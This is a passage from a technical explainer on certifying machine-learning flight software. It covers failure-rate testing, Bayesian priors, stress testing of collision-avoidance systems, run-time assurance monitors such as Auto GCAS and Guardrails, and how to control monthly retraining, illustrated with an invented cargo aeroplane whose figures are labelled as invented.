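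The limit on what anyone can show about software depends on the system and the evidence that engineers can collect about it. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) rejected later readings of their original paper as setting a fixed ceiling, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands. Their original argument still holds for the landing example, where no reasonable number of flights would by itself demonstrate a failure rate of 1 in 10 million.

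### Prior evidence

Engineers usually know something about the software before testing begins, because they have reviewed the design and may have proved some of its properties. An assessor who already expects a low failure rate needs fewer test landings to confirm it, but the evidence for that expectation has to be strong. If ten earlier projects used the same methods and all met their targets, an assessor who began with no opinion of those methods should give the eleventh project an 11/12 probability of meeting its target. The chance of missing it is still about 8 per cent, even assuming that the new project resembles the others.

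Assessors also struggle to express a belief about every possible failure rate. They may choose a mathematically convenient curve with assumptions they did not intend, and those assumptions can decide the result when a test produces no failures. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) develops an early form of conservative Bayesian inference, which addresses this problem. In the later version, assessors state only a partial belief, and the calculation uses the least favourable complete belief consistent with it.

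Let θ be the assessor's prior confidence that the failure rate is no higher than ε, a level stricter than the limit p. The least favourable belief places all of θ at exactly ε and the rest just above p. After n landings without failure, the theorem of Zhao and colleagues then gives

confidence that the rate is at most p ≥ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 and the assessor is 80 per cent confident, before testing, that the landing function achieves 1 in 100,000. She needs about 17,300 perfect landings to be 95 per cent confident that it meets the limit. If her prior confidence is 90 per cent, she needs about 8,300, and if it is 95 per cent, she needs none. If it is 50 per cent, she needs about 32,700, slightly more than in the calculation without a prior.

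The method's result reflects how little the assessor has assumed, but it can depend heavily on θ. She might base θ on the verification of a simple safety subsystem, or on how often similarly verified systems later turned out to be free of faults. Such records are scarce. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collects data on how often a "proved" property is false. The calculation still assumes a constant failure rate and independent trials.

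*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that, for road vehicles, fairly high prior confidence could reduce the required testing to a feasible amount. Prior confidence does not make testing feasible for every reliability target. Even with 90 per cent prior confidence in a failure rate of 1 in 100 million, the cargo fleet would need 8.3 million landings without a failure, or about 42 years of operation, to support a rate of 1 in 10 million.

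The method can also support staged deployment. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes recent work on road vehicles that limits early operation and makes claims only about a short period ahead, then extends both as the vehicles build up a record of safe operation. The cargo airline could begin with a few aeroplanes on easy runways, though it would still expose people to some risk while it gathered evidence.

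### Separate safety layers

Engineers can avoid having to demonstrate extreme reliability in any one program by designing the system so that no single program needs it. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance that never allowed designers to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection.

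The cargo aeroplane's split target follows the same principle. About 30,000 perfect landings would support the landing function's share of the target, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. If the monitor then caught all 2,995 failures in a test, testers could claim that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. The two tests take about 33,000 trials instead of 30 million. Each claim has 95 per cent confidence, so the combined claim has at least 90 per cent.

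But the 2,995 failures must resemble those the network will have in service. A network that passes its own test produces few failures, if any, so engineers have to create them, perhaps by blurring camera images or giving the network a false height. Testing the programs separately also gives no evidence about failures with a shared cause, such as low sun. Butler and Finelli's objection to voting systems applies here, so engineers need a reason in the design to expect few shared failures, such as a monitor that uses radio height and runway position instead of the camera.

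### Planning a test campaign

Most of the 30,000 landings will have to take place in a simulator, because the airline can't put the function into service before knowing whether it is safe enough. To estimate the failure rate, testers sample combinations of wind, visibility, runway water and aircraft weight as often as they occur in operation. To find faults, they choose hard cases. They should record the two sets of results separately, because including failures from the hard cases would make the estimated rate too high.

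Each scenario also needs a random seed for the gusts and sensor noise. With a fixed number of runs, testers estimate the overall rate best by using many scenarios with one seed each, because repeated runs of one scenario tend to give similar results. Repetition is useful after a failure. For example, if the network misses the runway once in low sun, testers might rerun that scenario with 200 seeds to see whether it fails nearly every time or only with an unlucky gust. They should store every seed so that engineers can replay the failure. If thread timing changes the software's behavior, the seed will not reproduce everything, so testers also have to record the order of events.

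Coverage of the operating domain is a separate measure. If testers divide crosswind, visibility and light into four bands each, and runway water and weight into three each, there are 576 combinations. Spreading 30,000 runs evenly would put about 52 in each combination, slightly fewer than the 59 needed to show a failure rate below 5 per cent in any one of them. Random draws would put thousands of runs in common conditions and perhaps none in the rarest.

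Testers can set a minimum number of runs for every combination. To correct for this afterwards, they multiply the failure rate in each combination by the share of real landings it represents, then add the results. The estimate depends on the accuracy of those shares, and conditions can still vary within a band. Zheng and colleagues warn that testing gives limited evidence about the safety of the whole system if it is based mainly on easier measures of coverage, namely how varied the inputs are or how many of a network's units they activate.

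### Checking the simulator against flight

Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to running millions of tests. Thirty million simulated landings of 17 seconds each would take 1,000 computers about six days, even if the simulations ran no faster than real flight. The National Research Council expected simulations of this size to provide a statistical basis for judging some systems. Littlewood and Strigini agreed in 2011 that fast computers had made very long tests feasible, but they argued that doubts about the test equipment and the oracle, the means of deciding whether each result is correct, then limited what those tests could show. For example, an oracle that checks the touchdown point but not the load on the landing gear would pass a landing that broke a wheel, provided the aircraft touched down in the right place.

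Engineers should check the simulator's parts first. They can run the network on recorded camera images and on simulated images of the same approaches, and compare its estimates of the runway's position. Then they can recreate whole flights in the simulator, using the measured wind and weight, and compare the simulated and actual touchdown points. The test is stronger if they write down the simulator's predictions before the flight, because they could otherwise adjust the simulator until it matched.

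A simulator must match the spread of flight results as well as their average. Suppose touchdown points follow a bell curve centred 450 metres past the threshold both in flight and in the simulator, but the standard deviation is 46 metres in flight and 30 in the simulator. About 1 in 900 real landings would then fall outside the zone of 300 to 600 metres, compared with fewer than 1 in a million simulated landings.

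Two hundred test flights would easily reveal that difference in spread, but little about rare events. Even if the simulator matched all 200, it could be wrong on up to 1.5 per cent of flights, at 95 per cent confidence. If it leaves out a kind of glare that causes 1 real failure in 10,000 landings, 30 million simulated landings will not expose the problem. Engineers should therefore use some flights to test the edges of the operating domain, where the simulator is most likely to be wrong and most failures may occur.

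### Importance sampling

In ordinary random (Monte Carlo) simulation, most runs are uneventful landings. Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common, then corrects for the change. If a condition x has probability p(x) in service and testers draw it with probability q(x), they weight each failure under that condition by p(x)/q(x). The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of runs.

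Suppose a severe gust occurs on 1 approach in 10,000 and makes the landing function fail half the time. The true failure rate is 5 in 100,000, so 30,000 ordinary runs would produce only one or two failures. Testers instead put the gust in half of 1,000 runs and see 250 failures. Each has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is

250 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00005,

which is correct. Ordinary simulation would need nearly 7 million runs to be as precise.

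The saving depends on knowing where failures occur. If the network also failed on 1 approach in 10,000 in calm air, for a reason nobody suspected, the 500 runs without the gust would have a 95 per cent chance of missing it. Testers would then report 5 failures in 100,000, comfortably within the limit, when the true figure was about 15. They would also be wrong if they had misjudged how often the gust occurs. If it occurred on 1 approach in 2,000, the failure rate from gusts alone would be five times their estimate.

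### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that uses reinforcement learning to search for disturbances that make a simulated system fail. Almost any system fails if the disturbances are extreme enough, so the program looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure.

Let sₜ be the state of the simulation at step t, xₜ the disturbance at that step and E the set of failures. The objective is to

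maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × …, subject to the final state being in E.

Here p(xₜ | sₜ) is the likelihood of a disturbance in the current state. Three moderate gusts, each with a probability of 1 in 20, have a joint probability of 1 in 8,000. The search would rank them above a single freak gust with a probability of 1 in a million if both caused a failure.

The program learns from a reward:

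- At each step before the end, it receives log p(xₜ | sₜ), so unlikely disturbances cost more. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods.
- If the run ends in failure, it receives a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends safely, it pays a penalty equal to the miss distance, which measures how close the run came to failure.

The miss distance guides the search before the search has found any failure. For the cargo aeroplane, the miss distance could be the distance between the wheels and the edge of the runway. A run that ends 2 metres inside the edge gets a smaller penalty than one that ends 10 metres inside, so the search tries more disturbances like those in the closer run.

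Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of choices. On each run, the program follows branches that have earned high rewards, adds a new branch, finishes the run with random choices and updates its estimates. It also tries branches it has rarely tried, in case an early result was misleading. The program controls the disturbances indirectly, by choosing seeds for the simulator's random number generator, and returns to an earlier point by replaying the same seeds. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that this was practical because the collision-avoidance simulator contained separate models of sensors, aircraft and pilots, which would be complicated to control one by one. Testers also don't need access to the software's internal state.

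### The ACAS X tests

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. The version they tested tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their height, and the FAA was developing it to replace an older system, TCAS. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. They drew two-aircraft encounters from a statistical model built from US radar data. They also ran a differential search, which looks for cases where one of two systems fails and the other does not.

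| Search | Encounters searched | Near mid-air collisions found |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, two aircraft | 100 | In 18 encounters |
| ACAS X, three aircraft | 100 | In 25 encounters |
| ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | 2,700 | 28, from 10 encounters |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X does not | 2,700 | 39, from 22 encounters |

Several failures in encounters between two aircraft depended on timing. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so the pilot started to climb from below the other aircraft. In some encounters with three aircraft, all three received conflicting messages and the same instruction, and they approached each other without gaining any vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

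Ordinary Monte Carlo simulation, run on the same computer for the same time, found no near mid-air collisions. This is strong evidence that the search finds failures faster. But when the search finds no failure in an encounter, nobody knows whether none exists or the search missed one.

The findings also depend on the simulator, so "most likely" means most likely in the model. Its sensors had no noise, and its pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay. It also left out the effect of early traffic warnings, so Lee and colleagues judged that sudden manoeuvres toward another aircraft were even rarer than the model predicted.

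Researchers have since applied adaptive stress testing to flight management systems, self-driving cars and large language models, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025). The review also warns that neither stress testing nor estimates of failure probability guarantee a system's performance, because they may not cover every scenario. In 2026, Zheng and colleagues proposed linking tests more closely to proofs by generating scenarios from a formal specification and using any failures to correct the proofs' assumptions. This could help the cargo aeroplane's developers if a simulated landing showed that the aeroplane climbs more slowly than a proof assumed, but the proposal is a research agenda and has not been tested.

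### Why faster searches do not give a failure rate

The search found near mid-air collisions in 18 per cent of two-aircraft encounters. The encounters started in positions likely to lead to a collision, and the program then chose disturbances to cause one, so this figure does not measure the risk to an aircraft. In a separate study that Lee and colleagues cite, ordinary simulation of nearly 6 million encounters estimated the risk for a later ACAS X prototype at about 1.7 in 10,000 per encounter (not per flight), roughly a thousandth of the search's figure.

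To get a failure rate, testers would have to add up the probability of every sequence that ends in failure, including the many the search never tried. The likelihood of the worst path covers only one sequence. Lee and colleagues reported a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for one failure, which they treat only as a relative measure. Any exact sequence of gusts or turns is extremely unlikely, even in a safe flight.

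Failure counts can also mislead people comparing two versions. Suppose a search finds 40 failures in the cargo aeroplane's March network and 10 in April's. If all 40 need a rare mix of ice and crosswind and the 10 occur in ordinary rain, April's network is more dangerous. Lee and colleagues found it reassuring that their differential search, like ordinary simulation, favoured ACAS X over TCAS. The 39 and 28 failures are weak evidence of how much safer ACAS X is, because the search kept up to ten paths from each encounter and several of those paths could describe nearly the same event.

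Testers can still use the search to improve an estimate. If it finds that the landing network fails in low sun on wet runways, they can test those conditions more often and weight the results to correct for the extra runs, as in importance sampling. They should also sample conditions at their natural frequency for a large share of runs, in case the search missed some failures. If engineers retrain the network to fix what the search found, testers need fresh scenarios for the final estimate.

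## Limiting unsafe actions during flight

Even if the invented cargo aeroplane's landing network meets its target of 1 failure in 10,000 landings, the fleet will still have about 20 failures a year. (All figures for the aeroplane are again invented.) Run-time assurance can stop most of these failures from becoming accidents. It uses a simpler, verified mechanism to monitor the network during the landing and limit or replace its commands. The mechanism only has to calculate whether the aeroplane could still escape if the network's next command were bad, not whether the network has read the runway correctly.

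### The four parts

The landing network is the main function, which engineers cannot fully verify. The monitor calculates how much room is left from the aeroplane's height, speed and position, and the decision logic uses that result to choose which command reaches the controls. The backup controller flies the verified climb away from the runway. The monitor, decision logic and backup controller stay the same when engineers retrain the network, so most of the evidence for them carries over from month to month.

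This arrangement is known as the Simplex architecture. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, credit it to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha and describe its later use in flight control and spacecraft. (It has nothing to do with the simplex method that Reluplex extends.) *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) expresses the decision logic as a rule:

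command = main function's command, if the predicted next state is in S; backup command, otherwise.

S contains the states from which the backup controller can still keep the aeroplane safe. An aeroplane 2 metres above the ground and descending fast has not crashed yet, but it is outside S because no manoeuvre can save it.

Engineers can calculate S before flight, or the aeroplane's computer can test each state as it arises by simulating the backup manoeuvre from there. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a version of the second method that doesn't require engineers to verify the backup controller in advance. The computer keeps the most recent simulated path that stayed safe, and the aircraft can return to that path at any time. Engineers have to verify the simulation instead.

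ASTM International published F3269, a standard practice for run-time assurance, in 2017. The first edition covered unmanned aircraft, and a 2021 revision widened it to aircraft systems in general. Developers can cite the standard when they propose using a monitor with a complex function, but they must still show that their own monitor and backup controller work.

### When the monitor must act

Suppose the hazard is touching down short of the runway. Until the aeroplane crosses the runway threshold, it must keep enough height for the backup controller to stop the descent. The barrier certificate used earlier put this height at v²/(2a), where v is the descent rate and a the upward acceleration, but it assumed that the backup controller was already flying. In practice, the sensors, computer, elevator and engines all take time to respond. Let τ be the total delay, including the time between the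 monitor's checks, and d the greatest downward acceleration the network could cause during it. The height needed is

R = vτ + dτ²/2 + (v + dτ)²/(2a) + m,

where m allows for error in the measured height. The first two terms give the height lost before the backup controller takes effect, and the third gives the height lost while it stops the descent.

If v is 3.5 metres per second, τ is 0.5 seconds, d is 1 metre per second squared, a is 0.7 and m is 1 metre, then

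R = 1.75 + 0.125 + 11.43 + 1 = 14.3 metres.

This is more than twice the 6.1 metres in the earlier example, which had a stronger climb and no delay. A normal approach crosses the threshold at 18 metres, so the monitor would not intervene. But if the delay were one second, R would rise to 19.5 metres and the monitor would abandon every normal approach.

The developers could fix this with a faster monitor, or with a limiter that stops the network from steepening the descent near the ground. With the limiter, d is zero, and even a one-second delay gives an R of 13.3 metres. Limiting the main function's commands therefore gives the monitor more time.

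Fighter aircraft need far more room. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) reconstructs the crash of an F-16 in Michigan in December 2020, in which a disoriented pilot died. At one point the aircraft was descending at 45 degrees and 550 knots. An immediate pull-up at 7 g would have used about 2,000 feet of height, while the 4 g the pilot is thought to have reached would have used 3,500 to 4,000. At that speed and angle, an aircraft loses about 650 feet every second, so a three-second delay loses about as much height as the 7 g pull-up.

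### Automatic ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies run-time assurance to a human pilot, who takes the place of the main function. Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, describes how it works. The computer scans a digital map of the terrain ahead and keeps the highest point at each distance, which reduces the landscape to a single profile. It then predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, in three parts:

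- During the delay, the aircraft continues its present motion.
- During the manoeuvre, the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.
- After the manoeuvre, the aircraft climbs away in a straight line.

The prediction accounts for the aircraft's weight, stores and available thrust. The computer compares the path with the terrain profile, allows for errors in both, and requests the recovery at the last moment it would still succeed. Once the aircraft is on a safe path, the system returns control to the pilot, as Shapiro explains in *Point of Recovery*, an Air Force magazine article.

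The designers ranked their requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. Doing no harm, Shapiro explains, means that the system must not make the aircraft lose control or exceed the limits of the airframe or the pilot. To avoid interference, the system must let pilots fly low, drop weapons and keep close formation without interruption.

In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, Swihart, Barfield and colleagues (2011) rank preventing collisions last, below avoiding nuisance warnings. This order makes practical sense because an F-16 spends far more time flying low on purpose than it does in danger of hitting the ground, and an unnecessary 5 g pull-up in close formation could itself cause a collision. Pilots may also switch off a system that keeps interrupting them.

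Auto GCAS waits until the last moment because of the second requirement. Its designers measured how late it acts by the available reaction time, which is how much later the recovery could start and still succeed. Skoog preferred this to distance because it accounts for dive angle, speed and aircraft performance. At 550 knots, three seconds correspond to about 2,000 feet of height in a 45-degree dive but only 240 feet in a 5-degree one. Test crews began with at least 4 seconds of available reaction time and worked down to no less than 1.5.

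The cargo aeroplane must also land on at least 97 per cent of its approaches, so the network and monitor together can abandon only about 6,000 approaches a year. If the developers added 5 metres to R for extra safety, the monitor alone would abandon that many in a few weeks.

The test team also had to decide whether a pilot could override a recovery. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, pilots insisted on keeping final authority, so the team at first let them override the system at any time. That view changed after tests. The system acts at the last moment and leaves no spare height, and Skoog said that even a slight override in the wrong direction sent the aircraft through its minimum altitude.

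Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure. If the recoveries were independent and typical of real emergencies, they would support a failure rate below about 1 in 560, at 95 per cent confidence. But the crews chose the dives in advance, so the tests are weaker evidence about situations nobody planned. Use in service provides some evidence about those situations. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. According to Shapiro, one of the pilots was a student who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g, and the aircraft recovered by itself. These are convincing examples of success, but a count of saves leaves out unnecessary recoveries and any crashes the system failed to prevent.

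### Control barrier functions

Auto GCAS takes control from the pilot all at once. With a control barrier function, the aircraft can instead tighten the limits on a command gradually as it gets closer to danger. Like a barrier certificate, the function must never fall below zero, so every safe state must have at least one available command that keeps the function at or above zero.

The earlier barrier certificate, B = height − v²/(2a), can serve as an example. If u is the upward acceleration the network commands, B changes at the rate −v + vu/a. Engineers can let B fall quickly while it is large but require it to level off as it nears zero:

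−v + vu/a ≥ −αB, which gives u ≥ a(1 − αB/v).

Let α be 0.5 per second, with a = 0.7 and v = 3.5 as before. When B is 20 metres, the network may accelerate downward at up to 1.3 metres per second squared. When B is 7 metres, it may not accelerate downward at all. When B reaches zero, it must command the full upward acceleration of 0.7. A filter passes any command that satisfies the inequality and replaces any other with the nearest one that does. (This example leaves out the delay τ, which engineers would have to add.)

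For a whole aircraft, the computer has to calculate how the barrier function changes with every quantity that describes the motion. This calculation becomes very demanding if the function comes from simulating a backup manoeuvre. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) avoid it in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* by blending the pilot's command with the backup controller's.

### How Guardrails blends commands

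Engineers give Guardrails a model of the aircraft, a set of limits such as a minimum altitude, and a backup manoeuvre. They also define a backup safe set, which is a small group of states within the limits. Once the aircraft is in one of these states, it stays within the group while the backup controller is flying. In the flight tests, the backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn, and the backup safe set consisted of states in which the aircraft had completed the turn.

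Many times a second, the computer simulates the backup manoeuvre over the next T seconds and calculates

h = min{margin inside the backup safe set at time T, smallest margin to any limit between now and T}.

If h is zero or more, the aircraft can reach the backup safe set without breaking a limit. For example, if an aircraft is diving 400 metres above its minimum altitude and would lose 300 metres before the backup controller levelled it off, h is 100 metres. When several limits apply, the computer uses the smallest margin, so engineers have to express the margins on comparable scales.

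The margin determines how much control the backup controller gets:

λ = exp(−β max(0, h))

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command.

The constant β determines how close to a limit the aircraft gets before the backup controller has much effect. Suppose β is 0.01 per metre, the pilot asks for a load factor of 0.5 g and the backup controller asks for 1.5 g. (Load factor is lift divided by weight, so it is 1 g in level flight.)

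| Predicted minimum margin, h | λ | Blended command |
|---|---|---|
| 300 metres | 0.05 | 0.55 g |
| 100 metres | 0.37 | 0.87 g |
| 0 metres | 1 | 1.5 g |

Doubling β would reduce λ at 100 metres from 0.37 to 0.14. The pilot would keep more control for longer, but the backup controller would then take over more sharply.

An average of two commands can be worse than either one. If the pilot turns left to avoid an obstacle and the backup controller turns right, the blend may send the aircraft straight ahead. Singletary and colleagues can still prove safety in their model, because h then shrinks until λ reaches 1 and the backup controller has full control. The proof also assumes that the main function's command does not jump when the aircraft's state changes slightly. A network that continues a landing on one image and abandons it on an almost identical one may not meet this assumption.

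### The X-62A flight tests

Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for flight-control research. They completed 14 test points over five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. A human pilot, not a learned controller, supplied the commands and tried to break the limits.

In the altitude test, the aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. The pilot tried to climb above the upper limit and then descend below the lower one, but the aircraft stayed within both. The backup controller never had complete control, because λ remained below 1. In other tests, the pilot flew toward a geofence, a boundary around the permitted airspace, and the aircraft turned to fly alongside it.

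Guardrails handled load factor more simply, restricting the command to between 0.2 and 4 g without predicting a margin. The measured load factor still exceeded these limits by fractions of a g because the real aircraft's response was more complicated than the model's. Singletary and colleagues report a 100 per cent success rate, but this counts completed test points, not flights in which every measurement stayed within its limit. They suggest setting the command limit slightly inside the real limit or using a better model of the response.

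The tests are good evidence that the method can run on a real jet and withstand a determined pilot, but 14 successes are very weak evidence of reliability. Even if they were independent, they would rule out only failure rates above 19 per cent. They also provide no direct evidence about learned controllers, which Guardrails is also intended to supervise. A network could reverse its command many times a second, whereas a person moves the stick fairly smoothly.

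Guardrails also left the pilot some control near the altitude limits. The Auto GCAS team had found this dangerous close to the ground, but the minimum altitude in the X-62A tests was thousands of feet above the ground. Engineers would need to test the same settings again before using them near terrain.

### Checking a complete plan before execution

A monitor has to act within a fraction of a second because an aircraft can't stop and wait. A Mars rover can stay still while engineers check its whole route. NASA did this before Perseverance made two drives planned with generative AI, 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres two days later.

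According to NASA, a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, identified rocks and sand ripples in pictures taken from orbit. It also used data on the slope of the ground, and then produced a route with waypoints, the places where the rover takes up new instructions. Engineers ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending anything to Mars. NASA says they did this to make sure the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software.

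*Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, an article by Anthropic, which developed the model, adds that people changed the route slightly. Ground-level images, which the model had not received, gave a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor, so the rover's drivers divided that part of the route more finely. The correction came from people with better information rather than from the simulation. If the simulation's map doesn't show a patch of sand properly, the simulated rover can still cross it safely. Two successful drives after such careful review are also weak evidence of how often the model's unreviewed routes would be safe.

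Perseverance's AutoNav system also protected it during the drive by steering around obstacles between waypoints, though Anthropic notes that the system can't plan far ahead. The two kinds of check work well together because people can examine the whole route in advance and the rover can respond to what its cameras see on the way.

The cargo aeroplane's developers could check part of a landing in the same way. Before the descent, a program could compare the planned path with a map of terrain and runways, and reject a path that led to a taxiway. But the aeroplane would still need its monitor, because the last 60 metres take 17 seconds and a gust can make the plan outdated in one second.

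### How run-time assurance can fail

Ice can make the monitor fail, as it did the barrier certificate, by making its model of the aeroplane wrong. If heavy ice reduces the upward acceleration from 0.7 to 0.5 metres per second squared, a monitor that waits until 14.3 metres acts too late, and the aeroplane hits the ground short of the runway, still descending at 1.9 metres per second. Planning for 0.5 would raise R to 18.9 metres, and the monitor would then abandon every normal approach. The developers would do better to keep the aeroplane out of heavy icing or measure how well it climbs before each landing.

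Systems that protect against unsafe flight can fail when their sensors do. The F-16 that crashed in Michigan had no automatic recovery system, but it had a system that warned the pilot when a 4 g pull-up would soon be too late. That system depended on a radar altimeter under the aircraft, which could not measure height at extreme angles. According to the U.S. Air Force, the aircraft stayed outside the altimeter's working range throughout the dive, so the pilot would have received no warning. Auto GCAS uses a terrain map instead, but it might not have helped either, because it requires the aircraft's position and the GPS had tracked no satellites during the flight.

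Designers must also decide what the system does when sensor data is doubtful. Skoog's first rule is that Auto GCAS should act only if doing so is reasonably certain not to make things worse, so it does nothing when its data is unreliable. For the cargo aeroplane, climbing is probably safer than doing nothing. An unnecessary climb uses some fuel and takes a few minutes, while continuing to land without a trustworthy height reading could destroy the aeroplane.

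A backup controller can prevent a crash only while a safe recovery is still possible. Swihart and colleagues give the example of a pilot who flies into a narrow canyon from which the aircraft can neither climb nor turn away, making a crash unavoidable. Auto GCAS has to act before the aircraft reaches that point, and its only recovery is to roll level and pull up. Over the runway, the cargo aeroplane similarly becomes too low at some point to climb away without touching the ground. If the network suddenly steers toward the runway's edge at a height of 3 metres, the backup controller may not be able to help.

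This undermines the calculation behind the safety target, which assumes the backup controller always succeeds. If 10 per cent of the network's failures begin too late for any escape, and each leads to a hazardous landing, the rate of uncontained hazardous landings is at least 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵, a hundred times the target. The developers would need a second backup for the last few metres, perhaps a simple controller that keeps the wings level and holds the runway heading until touchdown.

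**Repeated switching.** Suppose the backup controller raises the cargo aeroplane just above R, the decision logic returns control to the network, and the network makes the aeroplane descend again. This cycle could repeat until the aeroplane hit something. Engineers can prevent it by requiring a larger margin to return control to the network than to take it away. For a landing, a simpler rule is better. Once the backup controller takes over, the network gets no further control on that approach.

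Blending commands makes each change of control smoother but does not remove the problem. In the X-62A altitude test, the pilot kept pushing toward the limit, and the aircraft rose and fell gently near it as λ went up and down. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced this by giving the backup controller more control, but they prioritized the pilot's authority.

A monitor is also software, so it can contain errors. NASA uses a tool called Copilot to turn short descriptions of monitors into C, a programming language common in flight software. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that proves whether the generated code matches the description. The checker found several errors in Copilot, including a function that returned 1 for an input of 0 when it should have returned 0. Even when the code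 matches, the description may express the wrong rule. The monitor and the main function can also fail from the same cause, which the safety case has to address.

A monitor can miss hazards that it does not represent. If the cargo aeroplane lines up with a taxiway, a monitor that checks only height will let the landing continue. Guardrails had a milder problem of this kind. Its model left out changes in airspeed, and the X-62A lost speed rapidly in some tests while staying within every limit that Guardrails enforced. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch angle and on the angle at which the wings meet the air.

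Adding more hazards to the monitor helps only if one backup manoeuvre can handle them all at once. In a test that combined the geofence with altitude and load-factor limits, the X-62A banked to 75 degrees. A level turn at that angle requires 3.9 g, and the limit was 4 g, which left almost no lift for stopping a descent. The aircraft was high enough that it didn't need the extra lift. If it had reached the geofence while diving toward the minimum altitude, it might have been able to stay within either limit but not both, so Guardrails would have had to start the turn much earlier.

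## Controlling updates and learning after entry into service

Engineers retrain the invented cargo aeroplane's landing network every month but leave the monitor and backup controller unchanged. They need a procedure for deciding whether each new version of the network may fly. (All figures for the aeroplane are again invented.) Existing standards make this awkward. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a mismatch between machine learning, in which developers work in repeated cycles driven by data, and standards such as DO-178C, under which they are expected to complete and document each phase before starting the next.

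### Working out what a change affects

Developers start by recording what changed. For April's network, the record covers the new weights, the landings added to the training data, the training settings and how the network was converted to run on the aircraft's computer. Comparing it with March's record may reveal an unintended change, such as a new version of a software library that rescales images differently.

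They then go through the claims that supported the approval and decide which ones still hold.

| Claim | Effect of April's new weights | What the developers do |
|---|---|---|
| The pitch command stays between 0.5 and 4.0 degrees | None, because separate code limits the command | Confirm that the limiter is the same |
| Slight noise in a test image cannot push the command outside its limits | The old proof no longer applies | Rerun the proof |
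| The network fails on fewer than 1 landing in 10,000 | Unknown | Simulate new landings |
| The monitor misses fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 | Weaker, because the network may fail in new ways | Test the monitor against April's failures |
| The backup controller can climb away in time | None, if the limits on the network's commands are the same | Keep the old evidence |

The monitor's miss rate may not hold after engineers update the network, because testers measured it on the kinds of failure that earlier networks produced. This is easy to overlook when the monitor itself has not changed. If March's network tended to descend too early and April's tends to drift sideways, a monitor that mainly checks height will miss more failures than before. Zheng and colleagues recommend keeping a component's stated assumptions and expected properties as versioned documents, which engineers revise along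 with the model, its data and its operating domain.

Engineers also run both networks on the same simulated landings, with the same weather and random seeds. Suppose March's version touches down outside the intended zone on 300 of 30,000 landings and April's on 270. April's version misses the zone less often overall, but it could still miss on 40 landings that March's version got right. If 35 of those are at one airport with new runway markings, the developers can retrain April's version or not use it at that airport.

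Testing a new version every month also gives bad versions more chances to pass. A network that fails on 1 landing in 10,000 has a 5 per cent chance of completing 30,000 landings without a failure. If 12 such networks were tested in a year, the chance that at least one passed would be 46 per cent. The risk is greater if engineers reuse the same scenarios and retrain until the network passes them, so each version needs some new scenarios.

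### Why last month's landings do not carry over

Suppose the March version of a neural network completed 30,000 landings without a failure. Those landings are evidence about the March version's weights. The April version may respond differently to the same image, so it could fail on a landing that the March version would have handled.

The two versions will behave almost identically on most landings, and on those they succeed or fail together. This lets engineers carry over some of the evidence:

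April's failure rate ≤ March's failure rate + d × r,

where d is the share of landings on which the versions behave differently, and r is the share of those landings on which April's version fails.

If the versions differ on 1 landing in 500 and nobody has tested those landings, engineers have to assume that r could be 1. The addition is then 20 failures in 10,000 landings, which is 20 times the network's allowance. If testers show that r is below 1 per cent, the addition falls to 0.2 in 10,000. Showing this takes 299 failure-free landings on which the versions differ, and testers would have to simulate about 150,000 landings to find that many. After 12 such updates the additions total 2.4 in 10,000, so the original 30,000 landings no longer support the target.

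Simulated evidence is easy to replace, since 100 computers could repeat 30,000 landings in less than an hour and a half. Evidence from real flights is harder to replace, because the fleet makes only about 16,700 landings before the next software version arrives.

### Releasing a version and watching for failures

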